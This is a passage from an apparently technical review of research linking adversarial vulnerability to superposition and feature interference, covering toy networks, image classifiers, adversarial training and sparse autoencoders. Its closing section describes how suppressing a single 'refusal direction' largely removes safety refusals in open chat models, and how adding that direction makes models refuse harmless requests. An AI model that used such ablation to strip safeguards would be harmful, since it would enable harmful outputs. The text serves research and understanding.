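vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes its strength times its overlap with feature j.

### Small overlaps, large sums

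Interference stays small on natural inputs because most features are absent from any one input. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with feature j by either 0.05 or −0.05, which is typical of random directions in 400 dimensions. If a photograph activates ten of them at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.05 × √10, or 0.16. A ReLU unit with a bias of −0.3 would output zero for interference of this size, but the bias would also lower the unit's output by 0.3 when feature j is present.

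An attacker can instead change all 1,000 features by 0.02 each, raising those with positive overlap and lowering the rest. The contributions then no longer cancel, and feature j's reading rises by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if the feature were fully present. This change has a length of 0.02 × √1,000, or 0.63. A change of the same length to feature j alone would raise its reading by only 0.63.

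Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe this as a gap between average and worst cases, where a bias can suppress typical interference but not interference that an attacker has coordinated. They add that the damage can build up through a network, because false readings at one layer become inputs to the next.

Two features with similar directions rarely interfere on natural inputs if they rarely occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) criticizes most existing measures of interference for using only the directions. The directions matter more for an attacker who can activate any combination of features, including those that rarely occur together in natural inputs.

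### The best attack on a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues studied interference in a toy task. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. An encoder matrix W_e compresses the input x into a few dimensions, h = W_e x, and the score of class c is w_c·h, where w_c is the direction of class c. Unlike with photographs, the correct answer is known for every altered input, so an attack can be counted as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct answer doesn't.

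Suppose the network favours class j and the attacker wants class k. Adding δ to the input changes the lead of class k over class j by

(w_k − w_j)·(W_e δ) = δ·(W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)).

For a δ of fixed length, this dot product is largest when its two vectors point the same way. The best change within a Euclidean budget is therefore

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Each input entry changes in proportion to the overlap between its encoder direction and w_k − w_j. The evidence for a third class also changes if that class's direction overlaps with w_k − w_j.

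A network with four classes in two dimensions shows the effect. Its class directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and its encoder uses the same directions. The input has evidence of 0.65, 0.5, 0 and 0.05 for the four classes, so class 1 is correct. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the difference between the class directions, w₂ − w₁, is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four encoder directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The table shows a change of 0.05 in each input entry.

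| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.05 | −0.65 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.55 |

Classes 1 and 2 now have equal scores, although class 1 still has the most evidence. Half of the shift came from irrelevant entries. Evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1, and removing the evidence for class 4 raises the score of class 2. Increasing the evidence for class 3 from 0.05 to 0.06 makes the network answer "class 2".

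If the four classes had directions at right angles in four dimensions, each class's score would equal its evidence, and the same change would leave class 1 ahead by 0.60 to 0.55. The decision boundary would be only slightly further away. A change of length 0.106, compared with 0.1 in the table, would bring the two classes level, but only by making their evidence equal. Without overlap, the network's answer is always correct, so no attack can succeed in this task.

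The number of dimensions doesn't determine the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues describe two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions. Both use (1, 0) and (0, 1) for classes 1 and 2, but class 3 points along (1, 1) in one network and along (1, −1) in the other. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3 in the first network but sharply reduces it in the second.

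### Toy networks with and without overlap

Stevinson and colleagues compared the changes their formula predicts with those that projected gradient descent found in trained networks. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random changes it was 0. The figures for the two larger networks were the same when their outputs passed through a ReLU with a bias. Attacks that don't use the gradient matched the formula less closely. With 90 classes, the cosine similarity was 0.79 for a method that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs and 0.55 for one based on random search.

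A close match is expected in a linear network, because the formula is the gradient of the target's lead and projected gradient descent follows gradients. The formula also holds when no directions overlap, so, as Shi and colleagues note, it doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Experiments that change the overlap are more informative. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to be at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class. They also varied the numbers of classes and dimensions and measured robust accuracy.

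| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes makes the task harder even without overlap, but this can't explain the whole decline, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two. With one class per dimension, robust accuracy is below 100%, perhaps because ordinary mistakes and changes that altered the correct answer also count against it. The earlier result, in which none of 1,000 attacks succeeded against such a network, used the stricter definition of success.

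That result depends on a task that a network can solve perfectly. A network can also perfectly solve the spheres task of Gilmer and colleagues, and one with a perfect boundary had no adversarial inputs. Nobody knows of a perfect solution for photographs, so removing the overlap between features might not remove the errors there.

### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial input made for one network often fools another trained separately. Stevinson and colleagues propose that such networks share a pattern of feature overlaps. They prove that if one network's encoder and class directions are a rotated copy of another's, the best attack on both is the same, because rotation leaves every dot product unchanged. This is almost self-evident for linear networks, since the two networks give identical scores to every input, so networks that are only partly alike provide a better test.

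Stevinson and colleagues used datasets that differed in which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. In one the classes were independent, in a second they came in pairs, and in a third they formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and compared the cosines between class directions in every pair of networks. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between these cosines was 0.18 for independent classes, 0.47 for pairs and 0.92 for the ring. The share of attacks that transferred rose in the same order, from 5% to 33% to 98%.

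Their explanation is that training arranges features that often occur together so that they interfere less, and strong correlations in the data leave few arrangements that achieve this. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that interference between correlated features can help a network reconstruct them. The transfer experiment also can't separate the effect of shared geometry from that of shared behaviour, because networks with similar overlaps in this task compute similar functions.

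Image classifiers show some of the same regularity. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. The cosines between class directions correlated across random initializations at 0.99 when that layer had two dimensions and 0.80 when it had ten. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions.

The shared pattern disappeared in a stronger model. Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and added the same narrow layer. Its accuracy was near 100%, and its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the weaker networks had similar geometry because they confused the same classes, and that networks with almost no errors lack this shared confusion. They measured attack transfer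 only in the toy networks, but if attacks also transfer between the stronger ones, the geometry of the last layer can't be the reason.

There is some evidence that language models share interference patterns. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) found patterns common to two small models and used them to predictably change the behaviour of larger ones, including Llama 3.1 70B.

### The form of attacks on image classifiers

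In the vision transformers, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Stevinson and colleagues predicted such side effects from the output weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. ResNet-50 networks showed the same trend on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 to 0.33, while their clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%.

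Some of the high correlation in two dimensions arises because a successful attack has few directions to move in. If ten class directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the correlation over all ten classes equals the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual movement of the representation. Any successful attack must move the representation within 90 degrees of the predicted direction, because otherwise the target class couldn't overtake the original one. Even if every angle in that range were equally likely, the correlation would average about 0.64. The observed 0.89 is clearly higher, but 0.64 is a fairer baseline than zero.

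The low correlation in ten dimensions also has a geometric cause. With that many dimensions, ten classes can form the regular simplex of neural collapse, in which every pair of class directions has the same cosine. A push from one class towards another therefore has no predicted effect on the other eight, so there is almost nothing to correlate.

The narrow layers in these experiments are artificial, but Stevinson and colleagues found a similar effect in vision transformers without them. They trained models with a 384-dimensional final representation at increasing strengths of weight decay, then counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the representation's variance. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the count fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and measured side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

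Stevinson and colleagues conclude that ordinary regularization may accidentally create vulnerabilities, but their experiment measured the form of the attacks, not how often they succeeded. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, greatly improved accuracy under attack in the digit classifiers that Galloway and colleagues tested.

### Overlap and overall robustness

For the CIFAR-10 transformers, Stevinson and colleagues reported robust accuracy at each width, under an attack budget of 2/255. They also tested the networks on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. The last column gives the average absolute cosine between class directions, from their main set of runs.

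| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 0.12 |

Overlap fell to a fifth of its original value, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. Relative to clean accuracy, robustness declined slightly. The two-dimensional network still classified about 20% of its originally correct images correctly under attack, compared with about 15% for the ten-dimensional network.

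Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images followed clean accuracy and robust accuracy did not. But the figures also count against overlap as a predictor. Overlap correctly predicts the order of the four networks' robust accuracies, but it greatly overestimates the differences between them.

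One possible reason is that an attacker needs only one weakness, and removing overlap from the last layer leaves the others in place, including any overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and expect it to matter most in networks with little spare capacity. They could measure overlap in the last layer because each class has a known direction there. In earlier layers, researchers would first have to find the features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

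### Linearity and non-robust features

The best-known earlier explanation of adversarial examples is Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument, that many tiny pixel changes add up in a weighted sum. Interference adds up the same way, with overlaps in place of weights, and the toy network of Stevinson and colleagues is itself linear. Superposition also gives a reason why irrelevant inputs have any weight at all. If the feature directions were orthogonal, evidence for class 3 would not affect the scores of classes 1 and 2.

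Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They attacked a deep network that reads handwritten digits, then gave the altered images to a shallow linear classifier and to a model whose units respond only near particular points. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the deep network and the other model was 54.3%. Similar weights would produce this pattern whether or not they came from superposition.

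Linearity may not be a sufficient explanation either. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2016 argument that the real problem is a tilted decision boundary, which can lie close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. The paper itself proposes that the sets of inputs a network assigns to one class have far too many dimensions.

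Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. A faint texture that distinguishes cats from dogs in the dataset is useful, but it isn't robust if a change too small for a person to see can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

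In their main experiment, Ilyas et al. (2019) slightly altered CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network misclassified them, then labelled each image with that wrong class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. When each class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to classify real images.

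This also suggests why attacks transfer, since separately trained networks can learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images. Attacks made for the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images.

The two explanations differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to those that decide the answer, and fragile if it overlaps with them. The toy task supports the second view, because whether attacks succeed there depends on the width of the network, while the evidence in the data is equally reliable throughout. The mislabelled images support the first, although Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack on overlapping features would also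 activate real, useful features, which a new network could learn from. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects the two explanations by arguing that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks because it discards non-robust features.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, and list six known facts that it could explain, including the noise-like appearance of attacks and the high cost of adversarial training. Explaining known facts is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, because it is easier to do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed the link but made no firm claim about how far it accounts for adversarial examples in practice.

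There may be more than one kind of adversarial example. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starts. If an altered image left the average output of these copies almost unchanged, they classed it as an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one network. Otherwise, they treated the attack as manipulating real features of the data. On CIFAR-10, bugs made up a large share of successful attacks when only small changes to the image were allowed, while most attacks with larger allowed changes manipulated features.

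Their test can't show whether superposition is involved, because interference can produce both attacks that transfer and attacks that don't. In the toy task, attacks exploited overlapping directions whether the networks were trained with independent classes or with the ring of classes. With independent classes, 5% of attacks transferred, so most would count as bugs. With the ring, 98% transferred and would count as manipulating features.

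## Adversarial training and the amount of superposition

In image classifiers, the overlap between class directions predicted the form of an attack much better than whether it succeeded. But class directions are only a small part of what a network represents. A broader measure is the amount of superposition, meaning the number of features a layer represents per dimension. If superposition makes networks fragile, layers with more features per dimension should be easier to attack, and training that makes a network robust should reduce that ratio.

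### Counting features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues introduced this measurement in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network compresses a list of features x into m hidden units and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. After training, its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't, so adding up the squared lengths roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by the number of units gives

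features per dimension = ‖W‖²_F / m,

where ‖W‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the entries in W. A network that represents five features in two units has 2.5 features per dimension, and any value above 1 means superposition.

Elhage and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. The network represents more features in the same number of dimensions when the features are sparser. The adversarial attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

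The interference formula suggests why. Row i of WᵀW contains a 1 for feature i and that feature's overlap with every other feature. The best attack on the feature's reading points along this row, and an attack of length η moves the reading by η times the row's length. If all the columns have length 1 and spread evenly over the dimensions, the squared length of each row equals the number of features per dimension. With four features per dimension, an attack can move a reading twice as far as without overlap, which makes the squared error four times as large. This calculation leaves out the ReLU and the bias.

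When features are sparse, superposition gives the lowest average error, so even a network trained on unlimited data would keep it and remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on inputs of varying sparsity, from every feature always being present to each being absent 90% of the time. Elhage and colleagues had avoided gradient attacks because the gradient through a ReLU unit is zero when the unit outputs zero. Gorton and Lewis got around this by adding a little noise to each input before taking one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with features per dimension. When they repeated the original attack, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

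That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks differed only in sparsity, and anything else that rose steadily with sparsity would have correlated almost as well. Changing the sparsity also changes the data used to test the attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend, since inputs with fewer active features activate fewer ReLU units, leaving the attacker fewer active units to exploit.

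They then changed robustness instead, by training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network.

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition and robustness affect each other in toy networks. The second experiment shows that adversarial training lowers the measured number of features per dimension, but not that this reduction makes the networks robust. Training could lower the measure without removing any features. If every column of W shrank from length 1 to 0.9, the number of features and the angles between them would stay the same, but the measured features per dimension would fall by 19%. Each attack would also move the readings 19% less.

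Resisting small attacks doesn't seem to require removing superposition completely. Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training, and found that it reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length.

### Why the arrangement matters

Two results in the toy networks don't fit a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. First, Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability dropped when networks switched to arranging features in antipodal pairs, whose directions are exact opposites, even though the networks then had more superposition. Networks settle on this arrangement, which gives two features per dimension, over a wide range of sparsity.

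The ReLU probably explains the dip. The row calculation can't, because it gives the same answer for any even arrangement with two features per dimension. As in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, a present feature gives its opposite a clearly negative reading that a small attack can't raise above zero. The other features are at right angles to the pair, so the present feature doesn't affect them. If the same total overlap were spread over many features, more of their readings would lie just below the point where the ReLU switches on, and one attack could activate many of them.

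The second anomaly is that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their superposition level implied. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are harder to exploit than others. But when they drew the overlaps as graphs, robust and ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity had very similar patterns. Shorter columns or different biases might explain some of the extra robustness. Whatever the cause, using features per dimension to rank networks by robustness would put some of them in the wrong order.

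### Which features robust networks drop

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi tested whether robust networks represent fewer features or merely shrink them. The networks again had 100 features and 20 units, and a feature counted as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. At four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain the reduction in superposition.

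Elimadi chose those four levels because the difference appears consistently there. At 70% sparsity and below, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 98% and above both kept all of them. Dropping features therefore can't explain any robustness that adversarial training adds at the highest sparsity levels.

A second experiment used features whose robustness was known in advance. Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them fragile. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 fragile features. At the two highest sparsity levels, the ordinary network dropped none. The fragile features are the toy equivalent of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

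The perfect match is less surprising because the attacks were much larger than the fragile features. The attack budget was about 1 to 1.4 (a tenth of the average input's length), while a fragile feature could never exceed 0.2. An attacker could easily erase or fake any fragile feature, so representing them was of little use. Real features probably vary more gradually in strength, and nobody has shown that training separates them so cleanly.

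Elimadi also reports that the dropped features carried more interference, measured as the sum of a feature's cosines with all the others. Kept features scored close to −1, as a feature does when it has one exact opposite and its other cosines cancel out. Dropped features scored between 0 and 2 in the second experiment. But a column shorter than 0.01 may point in an arbitrary direction left over from training. Its cosines with the two members of an antipodal pair would cancel, giving a total near 0, already above −1. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that training dropped these features because they interfered.

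### Sparse autoencoders as a measure of superposition

To estimate the features of a real network, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's representation h from learned directions d:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c.

The set usually has several times as many directions as the layer has dimensions, and c is a fixed offset. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and its reconstruction while keeping most of the strengths z at zero. One common design keeps only the k largest strengths.

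Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on four ResNet-18 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. One network was trained normally and three were trained adversarially with increasingly large budgets. When k was 8, 16 or 32, reconstruction error fell as the networks became more robust. Gorton and Lewis take a lower error as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer features gives the autoencoder fewer to learn, represent at once or confuse. They could think of no other change that would lower the error.

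Another possible explanation is that each input activates fewer features. Suppose two layers both have 512 dimensions and 512 features at right angles, so neither has any superposition. Each input activates eight features equally strongly in the first layer and 16 in the second. An autoencoder with k = 8 can reconstruct the first layer's activations perfectly but misses about half of the squared length of the second layer's. A robust network that ignores faint textures might resemble the first layer, regardless of how much its features overlap.

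A low error also doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. They conclude that untested confounds limit what the ResNet-18 result shows about feature counts and interference.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features each image activated. At the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 under a single-step attack and 351 under projected gradient descent. The increase under projected gradient descent supports their explanation, because an attack that works through interference should activate many features at once. But the attacked representations may also take more features to reconstruct because they are unlike the autoencoder's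 training data. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that small changes to a language model's input can manipulate autoencoder features, which makes the features an unreliable guide to what an attack does inside the network.

### When robust networks use more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders differently and found that adversarial training can increase superposition. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share p of the total activation over many inputs, then define the effective number of features as

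F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives the paper's measure of superposition. In 100 toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of superposition calculated directly from the weights.

They applied the measure to small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

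| Networks | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | rose, at most to double |
| Small networks, ten classes | fell by up to 60% |
| ResNet-18, early layers | fell by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, deep layers | rose up to fourfold |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, deep layers | no rise |

Width mattered in the small networks too. Those with a single layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues propose that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by discarding features if they don't. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, a much harder task than distinguishing the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

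Bereska and colleagues say that their findings contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. Their measure doesn't support so strong a claim, because more features don't always mean more overlap. If a layer of 512 units went from 50 features to 100, all of them could still be at right angles to each other. F can also rise without any new features. In the example, evening out the shares of the same four features raises it from 2.6 to 4. The trends also combine counts from clean and attacked images, and attacks can themselves activate more features.

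Given these findings, the number of features is still a poor general predictor of robustness. A robust network may have more or fewer features than an ordinary one, depending on the task, the width and the layer, so a count could only be informative when comparing networks that match in all three.

A direct test would change the amount of superposition in real networks and then attack them, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. In related work, *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained image encoders in which each dimension tends to respond to a single kind of content. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, a classifier using these representations reached 48.1% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 34.4% for one using ordinary representations. It was also more robust to random noise in the images. These tests did not include adversarial attacks.

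### The nearest test in a language model

No study has yet varied the amount of superposition in a language model and measured how attack success changes, but some findings are suggestive. Gong et al. found that altering neurons shared by many features shifted the output of small language models more than altering other neurons did. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) lowered attack success rates by passing a model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, but their result doesn't show how much superposition the model itself had.

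The closest experiment is in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), which continued training two identical copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the same billion tokens, one normally and one adversarially. The attacks altered the vectors that represent the tokens rather than the text. Adversarial training reduced the increase in prediction loss caused by such an attack from 1.642 to 0.362.

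An autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model than for the ordinary model, and the two models' results from three random starts did not overlap. The robust model also activated fewer autoencoder features (1,196 versus 1,612) at the relevant words in a grammar test, where the task was to identify which of two named people was receiving something. Both models answered more than 99% of the questions correctly.

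Both results are in the same direction as those from ResNet-18, but the difference in reconstruction error is tiny compared with the 78% reduction in damage. Elimadi also found that the variance of the model's representations became more concentrated in a few directions as adversarial training grew stronger. This concentration makes a representation easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap. Because the models with more concentrated variance were also more robust, this kind of robustness doesn't require evenly spread variance.

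## The refusal direction in language models

A language model represents too many features to list, so nobody can measure all the overlaps between them. Researchers can instead start from one behaviour and look for the directions that control it. They have studied refusal most closely, and in many models a single direction has a surprisingly large effect on it.

### What refusal training adds

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it to hold conversations, answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. Some train it on example answers and refusals, and others on people's preferences between answers.

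Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that most of the refusal direction forms during fine-tuning. OLMo-3 suits this question because its developer publishes versions from every stage of training. Its final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction before fine-tuning. Estimates from different halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise can't explain the low figure. The model's directions for moral content changed much less, with a cosine similarity of 0.757.

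A single example in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) fits this result. Ablating, or suppressing, a chat model's own refusal direction stopped it from refusing, but ablating the direction from the model before fine-tuning did not. However, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models refused many harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a weak tendency to refuse as well as build something new.

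### Estimating the direction

The standard estimate comes from two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The model reads each prompt, and researchers record its activations at a chosen layer, usually at the fixed markers between the user's request and the model's reply. They average the activations over each set and subtract:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

Projecting a new prompt's representation onto r, scaled to length 1, gives a refusal reading for that prompt.

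Suppose representations have two dimensions, and the second records only prompt length. If the harmful prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), then r is (4, 0) and prompt length has no effect on the reading. But if the harmful prompts are also longer and average (5, 5), r becomes (4, 3). An average harmless prompt then has a reading of 2.0, while a harmless prompt at (1, 5) has a reading of 3.8 only because it is longer.

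The estimate therefore includes every systematic difference between the two sets. Careful matching removes some of these differences. For example, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) pairs a request about hacking into a government database with one about securing it. But matching can't separate harm from refusal, because a well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones.

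### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, suppressing a single direction largely removed refusal. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

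Refusal ablation had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The test's questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

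Arditi and colleagues chose each direction from many candidates because it had a strong effect on refusal. They call their result an existence proof, and say that the direction's meaning is unclear and might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others. They required that adding more of a direction should steadily increase refusal, and that suppressing it should stop refusal without changing the answers to harmless requests. They then searched for whole regions in which every direction had these properties. Such a region, called a concept cone, consists of all the combinations

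λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ above 0,

where the b's are N directions at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of the plane.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, but the weakest directions in each cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was slower in larger Qwen models, perhaps because their representations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest).

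The directions that define a cone are at right angles, but they can still affect each other. Suppose one layer contains a signal a along the first direction and b along the second, and the next layer adds a copy of a to the second signal. Suppressing the first direction then reduces the second signal from a + b to b. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect with a new refusal direction they found at right angles to the standard one. Suppressing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

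They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ).

Here x is the model's normal representation, and "x without μ" is the representation at the same layer when μ is suppressed throughout the network. When the condition holds, neither direction affects how strongly the other appears. The condition alone does not show that either direction affects refusal, because two directions that have no effect on the model's behavior could also satisfy it.

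Wollschläger and colleagues penalized departures from this condition during their search. They found several directions that approximately met it and affected refusal more than random directions did, although each new one tended to have less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing four of them together had more effect than suppressing the standard direction. They conclude that refusal depends on several distinct mechanisms. But they trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated using the standard direction, so the search may have favoured related directions.

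### Many directions, one control

Joad and colleagues also found many refusal directions but drew a different conclusion. They estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as human. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

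Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions had nearly the same effect: refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The wording of the replies varied, with one direction producing replies about not being human and another producing short expressions of confusion. At the strengths used in their main results, Gemma refused more than 90% of both kinds of request whichever direction they added, which left little room to see differences. Lower strengths gave a similar trade-off, although some directions took effect more gradually. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect.

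Both sets of findings could arise from a single control, as in the following simple model. Suppose refusal in later layers depends on one number, the projection of the representation onto a unit vector u. Adding a vector whose cosine with u is c raises this number by c times the vector's length. Any direction with a positive c can therefore cause refusal if the added vector is long enough. If the refusal signal lies along u, suppressing that direction removes a fraction c² of the signal's projection onto u.

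Now suppose each of the 11 directions is the sum of u and an equally long vector of its own, and these added vectors are at right angles to u and to each other. Every pair of directions then has a cosine of 0.5, similar to the real directions. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with u, so adding any of them has the same effect on refusal. But suppressing one removes half the signal, while suppressing the average of all 11 removes about 92%.

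Joad and colleagues found a similar contrast. Suppressing a single category's direction stopped between 0 and 74% of refusals, depending on the model and category, while suppressing a direction estimated from all the categories together stopped 70 to 87%. They also used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to all the categories, plus others specific to a style or subject.

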